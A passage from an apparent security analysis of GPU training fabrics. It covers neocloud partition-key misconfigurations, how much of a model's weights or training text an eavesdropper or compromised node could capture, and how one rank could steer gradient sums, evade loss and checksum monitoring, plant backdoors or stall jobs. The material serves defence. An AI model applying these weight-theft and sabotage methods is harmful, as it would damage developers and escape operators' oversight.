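The best public evidence on how operators configure these networks comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the firm's tests of 25 providers and 32 clusters between April and July 2026. Working from a customer's position, the testers looked for configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws. They found the InfiniBand problems with a standard package of diagnostic tools, which one provider had already installed on its cluster.

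#### 532 hostnames and endpoints

On one fabric, the provider had created a new partition but left the default partition active with full membership. It had also misconfigured the SA_Key. The testers queried the directory and stopped after it returned 532 hostnames and endpoints. Some of the names identified the other customers, and others belonged to the provider's internal partitions.

They told the provider to change the SA_Key and delete the default partition key. Oracle and NVIDIA instead recommend keeping the default partition but making customers limited members of it. This closes the path between customers while still letting their machines reach the subnet manager's services.

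#### 80 machines, but not the customer's own

In the second case, the testers' four machines were in a private partition, as they should have been, but were also full members of the default partition. The provider had not set an M_Key. The testers could find 80 machines on the fabric, even though they could not get their own machines to answer each other's test messages over InfiniBand.

The tools that found the 80 machines rely on subnet management packets, which partitions do not filter, so correct partitions alone probably would not have hidden those machines. An M_Key at protection level 2 or the firmware firewall should have hidden them.

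The provider said it had rushed to deliver the machines and had not finished preparing the cluster for production. That may well be true, and it makes the case weaker evidence about clusters in normal service. But it also shows that the provider could hand a cluster to an outside customer before anyone had checked the keys.

The same provider used one of its own login keys to administer every machine in the cluster. Anyone who obtained that key would have had administrator rights on all of them, however well the partitions worked.

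#### Earlier cases and a provider's response

SemiAnalysis had already found the same mistakes at two providers in autumn 2025 (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, April 2026). At FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese company, badly configured partition and SA keys let the testers see every other endpoint on the network. Ori, a London-based provider now part of Radiant, had misconfigured the same two keys.

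After that article appeared, a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence about visible endpoints. The provider was apparently FPT, since the sentence is about its network. According to Nanos and colleagues, the team argued that the wording could damage the brand and that the company's engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test. The finding is more credible because the provider evidently disputed the wording more than the facts.

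The fabric with 532 endpoints had the same two faulty keys as the 2025 cases. Nanos and colleagues do not name its provider, so the fabric could be one of the same networks, and these reports may not all describe separate failures.

#### Enforcement on the customer's own machine

Some clouds enforce part of the separation on a programmable network card inside the customer's machine. NVIDIA's BlueField card, for example, has its own processor and operating system. Cloud providers use it mainly on the front-end network, where it can run each customer's firewall rules. The card's default settings treat the machine's administrator as trusted, but in a bare-metal cloud the administrator is the customer.

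In early tests at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine on which the customer could reach the card through a private internal link. Such a customer might be able to change the rules meant to confine them. Any change to the card's software would also remain after the provider erased the machine's disk for the next customer. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that closes the link.

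Nanos and colleagues also point to CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards that may let a highly privileged user of the machine run their own code. Such flaws are a good reason to check partitions in the switch as well as on the card.

### What the tests do and do not establish

On the back-end networks, the testers obtained metadata about other machines and customers, but not the data those customers were processing. Hostnames can still be sensitive, because they can reveal that a particular company rents GPUs from a provider, and they give an attacker a list of machines to investigate.

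Nobody in these tests read another customer's RDMA traffic or wrote to another customer's memory. An attacker with full membership of a shared partition would still have to get past the network card's other checks. The testers stopped once they had found the exposed machines, so their results do not show whether they could have gone further.

At one provider, SemiAnalysis testers ran code on the machines of a second customer account that they had set up for the purpose. They got in through outdated and badly separated Kubernetes software, not through the fabric. At another provider, a monitoring system gave them access to measurements and logs from every customer, including a national intelligence agency. Attackers may therefore find easier ways to cross between customers than the training fabric.

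The tests also do not give a failure rate, because the article describes two examples of faulty keys from 32 clusters without giving full results, and some of the clusters may not have used InfiniBand. The sample was not random either. Providers supplied clusters for a review that could affect their reputation, which might have made them more careful than usual, although at least one delivered its cluster before it was ready.

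SemiAnalysis sells research about the companies it rates, and a dramatic article helps it attract readers. But it gave every provider its findings before publication, and reports that it received written confirmation of each fix or checked the fix itself. The findings are good evidence that commercial providers make these mistakes, but poor evidence of how often they do.

They are even weaker evidence about networks that an AI laboratory runs for itself. Such a network may have no outside customers to separate, and SemiAnalysis did not test one. Leading laboratories that rent capacity also take different precautions from ordinary customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider read-only access to their systems. A laboratory that rents an entire fabric has no other customers to be separated from.

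A laboratory that doesn't share its fabric still needs to protect the management keys. An intruder who gains administrator rights on one training machine has much the same access to the fabric as a hostile bare-metal customer, and could try to send the same management packets. NVIDIA's General profile, which is meant for a fabric with one customer, provides only a basic configuration. A laboratory that chose it because no one else uses its fabric could be exposed to such an intruder.

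## What could an attacker on the fabric read?

Anyone who can copy packets on a training fabric can normally read them, because RDMA traffic is unencrypted by default. How much of a model they would get depends mainly on how its developers split it across machines. In the published layout of one large model from 2026, each network card carried about 1.6% of the weights in every training step, and eight machines in the right places together carried all of them. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, repeatedly sends whole copies of the weights across the network. The training text is much harder to recover, at least from the very large batches used in the main stage of training.

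### What each way of splitting a model sends

The GPUs update the weights once per training step. They usually process the text for a step in several portions, called microbatches, so some exchanges happen once per step and others happen many times.

| Method | What GPUs send each other | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, and often updated weights | Once per step | Fabric |
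| Sharded data parallelism | Weights and gradients | Every microbatch | Fabric, or NVLink within small groups |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations | Every layer, every microbatch | NVLink |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Every stage boundary, every microbatch | Fabric |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens' hidden states | Every expert layer, every microbatch | NVLink, or the fabric for large groups |

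In many data-parallel jobs, a complete set of new weights crosses the network in every step. These jobs split the optimizer state among the copies of the model, so each GPU updates only part of the weights and collects the rest from its peers. Plain data parallelism, without this split, seems to expose only gradients.

Sharded data parallelism sends weights far more often. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) describe how NVIDIA trains models with up to two trillion weights. For each microbatch, the GPUs collect the weights twice and combine the gradients once, which by their count moves 1.5 times as much data as the single exchange of gradients in plain data parallelism. A step with eight microbatches therefore moves twelve times as much.

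Tensor parallelism needs the speed of NVLink, so its activations rarely reach the fabric. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, which is why developers can run it across machines.

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs, so the token's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents it at that point in the model) has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back.

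Whether hidden states reach the fabric depends on how many GPUs NVLink joins. In many clusters, it joins only the eight GPUs of one machine. According to *Dion3* (2026), Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, divides its experts 16 ways. On eight-GPU machines, its expert traffic would therefore have to use the fabric. In newer racks, NVLink joins 72 GPUs across 18 machines. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection kept both tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic inside such racks and connected the racks by RoCE. An eavesdropper on the fabric of a newer cluster therefore misses more of the hidden states.

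Even with larger racks, some weights still cross the fabric. To save memory, Fan and colleagues can divide each expert's weights among several racks, and the GPUs collect them over InfiniBand or RoCE for every microbatch. Very long texts also add traffic between racks. One run with million-token sequences split each sequence across two racks, which had to exchange intermediate results of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other.

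### How much of a model passes one network card?

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, gives enough detail for a calculation. SK Telecom has published the model's weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but a secret model could use the same layout.

A.X K2 has 688 billion weights. SK Telecom trained it on 512 GPUs in 64 machines, with eight pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism. It also divided the experts among eight GPUs and kept their traffic inside one machine. Each machine therefore held one stage, or an eighth of the model, and eight machines held copies of each stage. Each GPU held an eighth of its stage's experts, or about one sixty-fourth of the model.

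Eight GPUs, one in each of those eight machines, therefore held the same experts. After each step, each GPU updated an eighth of these experts' weights and received the rest from the other seven. Its network card sent the eighth it had updated and received the others, so an observer who recorded both directions would get all the expert weights that GPU held.

| What the attacker can observe | Share of the weights per step | Amount of data |
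|---|---|---|
| One network card | 1/64, or 1.6% | 11 GB |
| All eight cards of one machine | 1/8, or 12.5% | 86 GB |
| One machine from each of the eight stages | All | 688 GB |

The calculation assumes that each GPU has its own network card and that all stages are the same size. It counts one byte per weight, because SK Telecom sent the weights in an 8-bit format, and ignores the format's small scaling factors. It also treats every weight as part of an expert, which is nearly true. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the model's published dimensions imply that about 676 billion of its 688 billion weights are in the experts.

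To capture the whole model, the attacker needs eight machines, one from each stage. Eight chosen at random would meet that condition only about once in 264 tries. A switch could be a better position, because one that connected machines from all eight stages might carry the whole model.

The attacker would also get many chances to capture the weights. SK Telecom's figures for the length of training and the text per step imply that a step took about 50 seconds on average. An observer who missed some packets could fill the gaps from the next step, since one update changes the weights very little. Sending the captured weights out of the data centre would take longer, about an hour and a half for 688 gigabytes at one gigabit per second.

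The recording would be a reduced-precision copy of the model. It would lack the 32-bit master weights and the optimizer's records, which help in continuing training. This loss hardly matters to someone who only wants to run the model, because SK Telecom distributes A.X K2 in an 8-bit format.

An attacker could read much more if the same 64 machines had sharded every weight across all 512 GPUs, with no pipeline stages or expert groups. Each machine would store only a sixty-fourth of the model and would have to collect the rest from the others for every microbatch, so an attacker could capture the whole model by recording one machine's traffic.

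This also changes what an attacker can gain by compromising a member node. In A.X K2's layout, a compromised machine already holds one eighth of the weights in its GPUs, and the updates it receives over the fabric are for that same eighth. With full sharding, the training job also sends the machine the rest of the weights.

### Why does reinforcement learning send whole models?

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, other software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that good attempts become more likely. Developers often run the attempts and the training on separate GPUs, so the trainer has to keep sending its latest weights to the machines that generate the attempts.

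*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes such a system for the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. After every step, the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes of 16-bit weights to 24 GPUs. Each update takes 15 to 18 seconds, mostly because the software has to gather, convert and load the weights. The transfer itself would take less than a second per receiving machine.

This traffic would be much more useful to an eavesdropper than A.X K2's. Rank 0 sends all of it, so one machine's outgoing traffic contains every weight in the transfer. The trainer has also already reassembled each layer from its slices and given the weights the names they have in the model's ordinary files. A recording of under 20 seconds would contain the whole model except for a 95-gibibyte lookup table, which never changes during training and which each receiver already has.

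Other systems spread the transfer over many network cards. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *fabric-lib* that existing frameworks usually gather the weights at the trainer's first rank, whose network card limits the speed. In their system, built for the search company Perplexity, every training GPU writes directly into the memory of the generating GPUs. It moved Kimi K2's weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in about 1.2 seconds.

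Licker and colleagues made this change for speed, but it also reduces what an observer can read at any one card. They divided the experts among 32 generating GPUs, so each GPU receives about 1/32 of the model, or roughly 31 gigabytes at one byte per weight. With eight GPUs per machine, an attacker would need to watch four receiving machines to get a complete copy, compared with eight for A.X K2's layout, which held a smaller model.

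Reinforcement learning also increases the number of machines that receive weights. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks to train Beam this way, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs running the model for each GPU training it. About four fifths of the GPUs therefore ran the model and needed regular weight updates. The model's tools and test programs ran in separate sandboxes, which don't need the weights.

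Some of these transfers may leave the training fabric. *TensorHub* (2026) reports tests of a system for distributing weights to generating machines in another data centre and on spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back. An operator who protects only the fabric inside the trainer's building would leave such a route unprotected.

### What do gradients reveal about the training text?

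Gradients are calculated from the training text, so an attacker who reads them may be able to reconstruct that text. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced this idea, called gradient inversion. Most later work concerns federated learning, in which hospitals, phones or other participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server.

In the basic attack, the attacker records a gradient g* and generates a random batch of data B. The attacker uses a copy of the model to calculate the gradient g(B) that this batch would produce, then repeatedly adjusts B to reduce the distance between g(B) and g*. If the two gradients match closely enough, B may resemble the original data. For text, the attacker adjusts embeddings, which are numerical representations of words, then replaces each one with the word whose embedding is nearest.

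*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) states the usual conditions for gradient inversion. The attacker can intercept what a participant sends to the server, and knows the model's design and all its weights. Someone observing a link on a training fabric meets the first condition but may not meet the second. For example, someone who tapped a cable between two of Meta's buildings would see gradients but few or none of the weights needed to interpret them.

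Text is harder to recover than images because words are discrete, so a small error in a recovered embedding can produce the wrong word, whereas a slightly wrong pixel still looks right. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), early attacks on text reused methods designed for images, and their success depended heavily on the random starting point. Later attacks used a second language model to favour plausible sentences.

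#### Results with larger batches

A gradient usually combines the effects of many texts. *MineGrad* (2026) shows how this affects an attack on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. The attack recovers the embedding of the word at a given position, or the average of the embeddings at that position if there are several texts. The attacker then compares this average with every word in the vocabulary and picks the best matches. If a batch has four texts, the attacker might get four likely words for the tenth position but would still have to work out which text each belongs to.

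*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for larger batches. Its attack treats the gradient as a mixture of a few signals from a large set of possible ones. It was tested on several families of language models and in five languages. With batches of 16 long texts, the attack reconstructed much more than earlier attacks, and it still recovered some meaningful text with batches of 128.

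Large training jobs combine far more texts in each gradient. In the first two stages of A.X K2's training, each full-size step used 16,384 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the final gradient combined 128 times as many texts as Li and Li's largest test. In fine-tuning, SK Telecom used only 128 sequences per step, but each had room for 128,000 tokens and could contain many separate examples.

However, an observer on the fabric can work from the intermediate messages instead of the final sum. In the four-GPU example at the start, rank 1 receives 1 from rank 0 and sends 4 to rank 2. Someone who sees both messages can subtract to learn that rank 1's own number was 3. For A.X K2, the same subtraction could isolate one machine's contribution, which covered 2,048 sequences per full-size step. That is still 16 times the largest batch that Li and Li tested.

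Sharded data parallelism might mix far fewer sequences into each gradient, because the GPUs combine gradients after every microbatch instead of once per step. A microbatch may contain only a few sequences per GPU; SK Telecom used four, and later one. In principle, an attacker could then use subtraction to recover gradients from batches as small as those in the successful experiments. The attacker would first have to work out which packets belong to which part of the gradient, and rounding would make the result less precise. This attack is inferred from how the exchanges work and has not been demonstrated on a training cluster.

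The danger also depends on what the text contains. Much of A.X K2's training data came from public web collections, so recovering a few sentences would do little harm, although a competitor might want to know how SK Telecom mixed its sources. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical records or private code has more to lose, and fine-tuning often uses smaller batches.

#### Following the weights through their updates

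Gradients could also reveal a fine-tuned model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model whose original weights are public. An attacker who recorded the combined gradient at every step and knew the optimizer's settings could apply the same updates to the public weights and get a near copy of the private model. This would be difficult in practice, because a missed step or a wrong setting would introduce errors, but operators should still treat gradients as sensitive.

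### What do activations reveal?

Pipeline parallelism sends a lot of activations across the fabric. In A.X K2's layout, each GPU handled about a million tokens per full-size step, and each token's hidden state was 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, a card carried about 15 gigabytes for each stage boundary in each of the forward and backward passes. That is more than the 11 gigabytes of weights it carried in the same step.

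A hidden state belongs to one token, so the attacker doesn't have to separate that token from thousands of others, as they would with a gradient. At the start of the model, the hidden state is the token's embedding, which anyone with the embedding table can match to the token. Later layers mix in information from earlier tokens but, in a typical language model, not from tokens that come afterwards.

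An attacker with the recorded hidden states and the weights of the layers that produced them could recover the text from left to right. They would run each possible first token through those layers and compare the result with the recorded hidden state, then do the same for the second token, and so on. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, so trying every one at each position would take a lot of computing, but trying likely tokens first would shorten the search.

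This argument follows from how language models work, and the gradient experiments above do not test it. Rounding could make two candidates hard to tell apart, and the attacker would need weights from about the same step as the recording, but these obstacles look smaller than those for gradients. If training text is confidential, eavesdropping between pipeline stages is probably a greater concern than eavesdropping on the gradient exchange.

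Hidden states can also help someone copy a model's abilities. Reflection trained Beam partly by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Its teacher servers send hidden states over the network, and the trainer reconstructs the teacher's full predictions from them. An attacker who recorded these hidden states and had the teacher's output layer could use them to train their own student.

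### Reading memory directly

The methods described so far copy data as it passes. An attacker could instead use an RDMA read to request the contents of a chosen region of another machine's memory from that machine's network card. The attacker would not have to wait for the job to send the data, but the request would have to pass the card's checks.

NCCL's data connections don't allow remote reads, and Licker and colleagues also use writes because they found reads too slow for their purposes. If a job uses only such software, an attacker on the fabric has little opportunity to read memory, however many keys they collect. Storage programs and other weight-transfer software may differ, so an operator has to check each one.

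If any of these programs allows reads, the amount of registered memory limits how much an attacker could read. *WeightBridge* (2026), a library for sending weights in reinforcement learning, uses a 4-gibibyte buffer per receiving worker by default and refills it until the transfer is complete. A read of that buffer would return only the portion in transit. Si and colleagues describe how Meta's version of NCCL registers PyTorch's own data, so a read could return whole sets of weights or activations if the memory's owner allowed it.

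NVLink could give an attacker another way to read weights. Fan and colleagues have an option that registers the stored weights so that GPUs in the same group can access each other's memory directly. In a 72-GPU rack, that group can extend across many machines. An attacker who controlled one machine could probably use the training process's own access to read weights on the others. Encrypting the fabric would not prevent this, because the data would never cross it.

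### What each attacker could read

| Position | By recording traffic | By reading memory directly |
|---|---|---|
| Network outsider | Nothing on the fabric | Nothing, unless an exposed port first lets them into a machine |
| Local user | Normally nothing | Regions that allow remote reads, if they can forge a request with a valid key |
| Member node | Whatever its own cards send and receive, up to the whole model with full sharding | Its own GPUs' memory, and peers' memory where the software allows it |
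| Co-tenant | Nothing, if segmentation works | Nothing, if segmentation works |
| Link observer | Everything on that link | Nothing by copying alone, but any keys in the traffic would help them forge a request |

A network outsider, a local user or a co-tenant is poorly placed to record a training job's traffic because switches, unlike open Wi-Fi, normally deliver each packet only to its destination. Each would first have to become a member node or take over a switch.

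The member node is probably the most realistic threat to the weights, because the attacker needs only one compromised machine among thousands and the job sends it data as part of normal operation. A link observer's best target is the sender of the weights in a reinforcement learning job that gathers them at one rank.

None of the studies, advisories and security tests discussed so far documents a theft of weights from a training fabric. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. An attacker can copy traffic at a switch without disrupting the training job, network cards normally keep no record of the reads they process, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

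## What could an attacker on the fabric change or stop?

An attacker who controls one machine in a training job could stop the job, and could probably damage the model in ways that ordinary monitoring would miss. It is harder to make a specific change to the model, such as adding a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user types a particular word. Researchers have planted such behaviours by controlling a single participant, but only in small models and experimental set-ups. An attacker outside the job is more likely to succeed in interrupting it than in making a specific change to the model.

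### How one rank can set the sum

In data parallelism, the GPUs divide the total from the all-reduce by the number of contributors, so each update is based on a plain average. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one dishonest contributor can move this average, or any other weighted sum of gradients, to any value.

Suppose n workers contribute the gradients V₁ to Vₙ, and the job combines them as λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where every weight λ is nonzero. An attacker who controls the last worker can make the result any vector U by subtracting the other workers' weighted gradients from U, dividing the difference by λₙ and sending that. The other contributions cancel out, leaving exactly U. In an all-reduce every λ is 1, so the attacker only has to send U minus the sum of the other gradients.

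In the four-GPU example from the start, suppose an attacker controls rank 3 and wants to reverse the update:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks 0, 1 and 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rank 3's honest gradient | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Honest total | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Total the attacker wants | −10 | −5 | −8 | −7 |
| What rank 3 sends instead | −16 | −9 | −11 | −12 |

The reversed total makes the model slightly worse at its task instead of slightly better. It has the same length, or norm, as the correct total, about 15.4 (the square root of 10² + 5² + 8² + 7²), so an operator who recorded only the norm would see nothing unusual.

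Rank 3's contribution is 3.6 times as long as its honest one, which would look suspicious if anyone examined it separately. This ratio grows with the size of the job. If 1,000 ranks all had similar gradients, one of them would have to send about 2,000 times its usual gradient to reverse the total.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a different way to combine gradients that picks the single contribution closest to its nearest neighbours. It can tolerate f dishonest workers if there are more than 2f + 2 workers in total and the honest gradients agree closely enough. But some machine has to collect every gradient and compare every pair, which means almost 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 workers. A ring all-reduce is fast partly because it avoids collecting the separate contributions on any one machine.

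### What the attacker sees in time

The proof assumes that the dishonest worker knows every other worker's gradients before it sends its own. In a real job, all workers calculate their gradients at the same time. The ring that Hu and colleagues describe still gives the attacker some of this knowledge, because each GPU receives a partial sum before it adds its own gradients.

In the first column of the example, rank 3 comes last. It receives the other three ranks' sum, 6, before adding its own value, so an attacker controlling it can choose the total that the other ranks will copy. The other columns start from different ranks, so rank 3 receives only some of the other ranks' contributions, or none, before adding its own. In a ring of k GPUs, each GPU comes last for 1/k of the gradient. An attacker with an altered copy of NCCL could therefore choose that share of the total exactly in every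 training step. This follows from the order of the steps in the ring, not from an experiment.

Rank 3 also forwards some finished totals and could alter those. The ranks that had already received the correct total would then end up with different weights from the rest, and comparing checksums of the model copies would reveal the mismatch. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that such a comparison does not address errors that spread through the sum itself. Every copy then receives the same wrong total, so the checksums match.

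An attacker has a simpler method against jobs that split the optimizer state, because GPUs in these jobs install new weights that other GPUs have calculated. In A.X K2's layout, the eight GPUs of one machine produced the new values for 1/64 of the model, or almost 11 billion weights, in every step. An attacker with administrator rights on that machine could send different values without influencing an average. The other machines do not repeat the calculation, so they would have nothing to compare the new weights with. This, too, is an inference from the design.

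### Clipping and the optimizer

Most jobs clip gradients to limit the effect of unusually large ones. If the norm of the combined gradient exceeds a threshold τ, the software scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals τ. Altenbernd and colleagues used a threshold of 1, which is common.

Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so the reversed total in the example shrinks to about (−0.65, −0.32, −0.52, −0.45) but still points the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) made a related point about defences against dishonest workers. Those defences limited how far the combined gradient could be from the true one, but whether a model improves depends on the gradient's direction.

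Clipping can even help an attacker who does not know the other gradients, because a very large contribution outweighs them. If rank 3 sent (1000, 0, 0, 0), the total would be (1006, 4, 3, 5), and clipping would reduce it to about (1.000, 0.004, 0.003, 0.005). The result has a normal size and points almost exactly in the attacker's direction. The attacker risks detection, however, because the norm before clipping jumps from 15 to 1,006, and operators often record that number.

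The optimizer limits how much a single altered gradient can change the model. AdamW, a common choice, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so an enormous gradient also enlarges the divisor. With the settings Altenbernd and colleagues used, one enormous gradient can move a weight by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. To make a big change through gradients, an attacker would have to tamper with many steps, which gives the operator more chances to notice. This limit does not apply to an attacker who sends altered weights, because weights are sent after the optimizer has run.

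### Which wrong values get noticed?

Faulty hardware offers some evidence about how well operators would notice tampering. In *silent data corruption*, a processor calculates a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because they calculated incorrectly. They used software that gives identical results on any two healthy machines. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm.

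Operators mainly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. During pre-training, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, while the weights drifted steadily apart. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most faulty machines still produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. On one set of questions, all but one of the faulty machines changed fewer answers than reshuffling the training examples did (6.7%). On the remaining machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model's accuracy fell from about 91% to zero.

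Altenbernd and colleagues instead introduced errors on purpose, by flipping bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Each number had a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and seven bits for its digits. In their first test, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss:

| Bit flipped | Typical effect |
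|---|---|
| Sign or digits | No noticeable change in the loss |
| Middle of the exponent | Higher loss |
| Top of the exponent | Invalid values, known as NaN ("not a number"), which can halt training |

Errors did the most harm in the backward pass, the part of each step that calculates the gradients. There, some flips raised the norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. More frequent errors also did more harm in the smallest model. Errors in every step raised its final loss from 4.30 to 7.38, errors in one step in 100 raised it to 4.33, and errors in one step in 1,000 made no measurable difference.

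Altenbernd and colleagues also found that if the gradient norm becomes infinite, which is easy to detect, clipping multiplies every gradient by zero and the optimizer continues in the direction of earlier steps. In a data-parallel job, one rank could therefore waste a whole step's work by thousands of GPUs. They argue this from the clipping formula and did not test it on more than one GPU.

An error that changes the loss only modestly at first can still have a lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in different parts of two models, with 124 and 135 million weights, during 1% of training steps. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine which earlier words the model attends to, raised the loss only modestly at first but left the largest increase at the end. Errors in several other parts caused bigger jumps that mostly faded.

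### Why random errors are a poor guide to an attack

Random errors tend to cancel each other out, but an attacker can make every error point the same way. Over 10,000 steps, errors in a constant direction add up to 10,000 times a single error, compared with about 100 times for random errors of the same size. Flipping some sign bits at random had no noticeable effect on the loss, but flipping all the signs of the combined gradient reverses the update.

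An attacker can also avoid whatever the operator watches. Hardware faults sometimes produce extremely large numbers that trigger an alarm, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not send those. Some detection methods also rely on the suspect machine. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step when it finds one. Repeating the step brought the loss back to normal, and the method slowed training by only about 1%. It works because a hardware fault is unlikely to recur in exactly the same way, but a compromised machine could repeat the same wrong answer or report false measurements.

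In another respect, the experiments exaggerate what an attacker could do. The faulty machine did all the training, so its errors weren't averaged with correct gradients from other machines. In a job with 1,000 data-parallel copies, a 5.1% error in one copy's gradient would change the average by about 0.005%. To have the same effect, an attacker on one machine would have to send much larger errors or alter weights directly.

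### Backdoors planted by a participant

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Most experiments on planting one from inside a training job concern decentralised training, in which people or organisations that may not trust each other train a model together over the internet. A dishonest participant in such training has much the same access as an attacker on a member node.

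In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a model with one billion weights into four pipeline stages and let an attacker control the second. The attacker handled activations but never saw the text. Before joint training began, the attacker worked out changes to the stage's weights that would make the model answer harmful requests containing a trigger word. The attacker then added these changes gradually while the participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

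The finished model complied with 94% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. The loss on test data hardly changed, so the other participants would not have detected the attack by monitoring it. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked for about 60% of the requests, but safety training removed it when the attacker had added all the changes at once.

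The attack required a complete copy of the original model and knowledge of which layers the attacker's stage contained. Participants in decentralised training normally have a complete copy because they start from a public model. An intruder in a laboratory fine-tuning a secret model might have only one stage and would first have to obtain the rest. Each stage in the experiment ran on a single machine, but a large job has several copies of each stage. The attacker's changes would reach the other copies only if the job distributed weights from the compromised machine, as A.X K2's layout does.

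*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies organisations that each train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and combine it with their neighbours' adapters after every round. It reports that a single dishonest participant could make its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger. The attack worked 48% to 63% of the time on average, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. When each participant tested incoming adapters before combining them, the rate fell to at most 2.2%. This check requires receiving each adapter separately. Ranks in an all-reduce receive only sums, so they could not use it without changing how they exchange gradients.

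Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested cruder sabotage at a larger scale in *SENTINEL*. They trained models with up to four billion weights on up to 176 workers, some of which sent false activations or gradients to the next stage. The false data included random numbers, reversed signs, outdated values and noise designed to look normal. Trusted machines between the stages compared each message with a running average of earlier ones. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, these machines caught the most damaging attacks more often than the weak ones.

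Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks their method misses have little effect on training. This makes undetected sabotage less worrying, but an undetected attack could still plant a backdoor, because the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted hardly affected the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues' method also assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that attackers control fewer than half the workers in each stage. Even when these assumptions hold, finding the attacker is difficult. An error in an early stage can grow as it passes through the model and become obvious only several stages later, where an honest machine may get the blame.

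### Stopping or slowing a job

Stopping a job takes much less skill. If rank 9 of the sixteen-rank job stops sending during a ring all-reduce, rank 10 soon has nothing to forward, then neither does rank 11, and before long all sixteen ranks are waiting. By default, PyTorch times out a stalled NCCL operation after ten minutes. With 98,000 GPUs, that wait wastes about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the job may then lose its progress since the last checkpoint.

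An attacker on a member node only has to stop sending. Attackers elsewhere have to interfere with the network or with a network card, and Taranov and colleagues tested three ways to do that. They used storage programs and benchmark traffic, so whether the methods would work against training is an inference:

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Result in the tests | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
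| False congestion notices | Administrator rights on a machine that can reach the victim | Speed fell from 2,713 to 0.04 megabytes per second | Could slow a whole ring |
| False disconnection requests | An ordinary account on the network, and the connection's keys | Programs closed working connections | Could cut off storage, but not NCCL's own connections |
| Using up all connections | An ordinary account on the same machine | No program could open a new connection | Could prevent a job from starting or restarting |

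#### False congestion notices

When a link is overloaded, switches mark the packets that pass through it. The receiving card then sends the sender a notice to slow down. Cards do not authenticate these notices. To forge one, an attacker needs the network addresses and the victim's queue pair number, which the cards assigned predictably. The attacker does not have to guess a sequence number.

Taranov and colleagues slowed a RoCE card by sending it ten million false notices over 20 seconds. At the reduced speed, a GPU in the earlier ring of eight would take about three hours to send its 448 megabytes, instead of a sixth of a second. An attacker would need to slow only one connection, because every other GPU in the ring would have to wait. The slowdown depends on how the card reacts to such notices, which operators can configure, and the team measured it on older and slower hardware than current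 clusters use.

A three-hour delay would exceed PyTorch's time limit and stop the job. An attack that only halved the speed of one connection might last longer, because engineers would probably look for a bad cable first.

#### False disconnection requests

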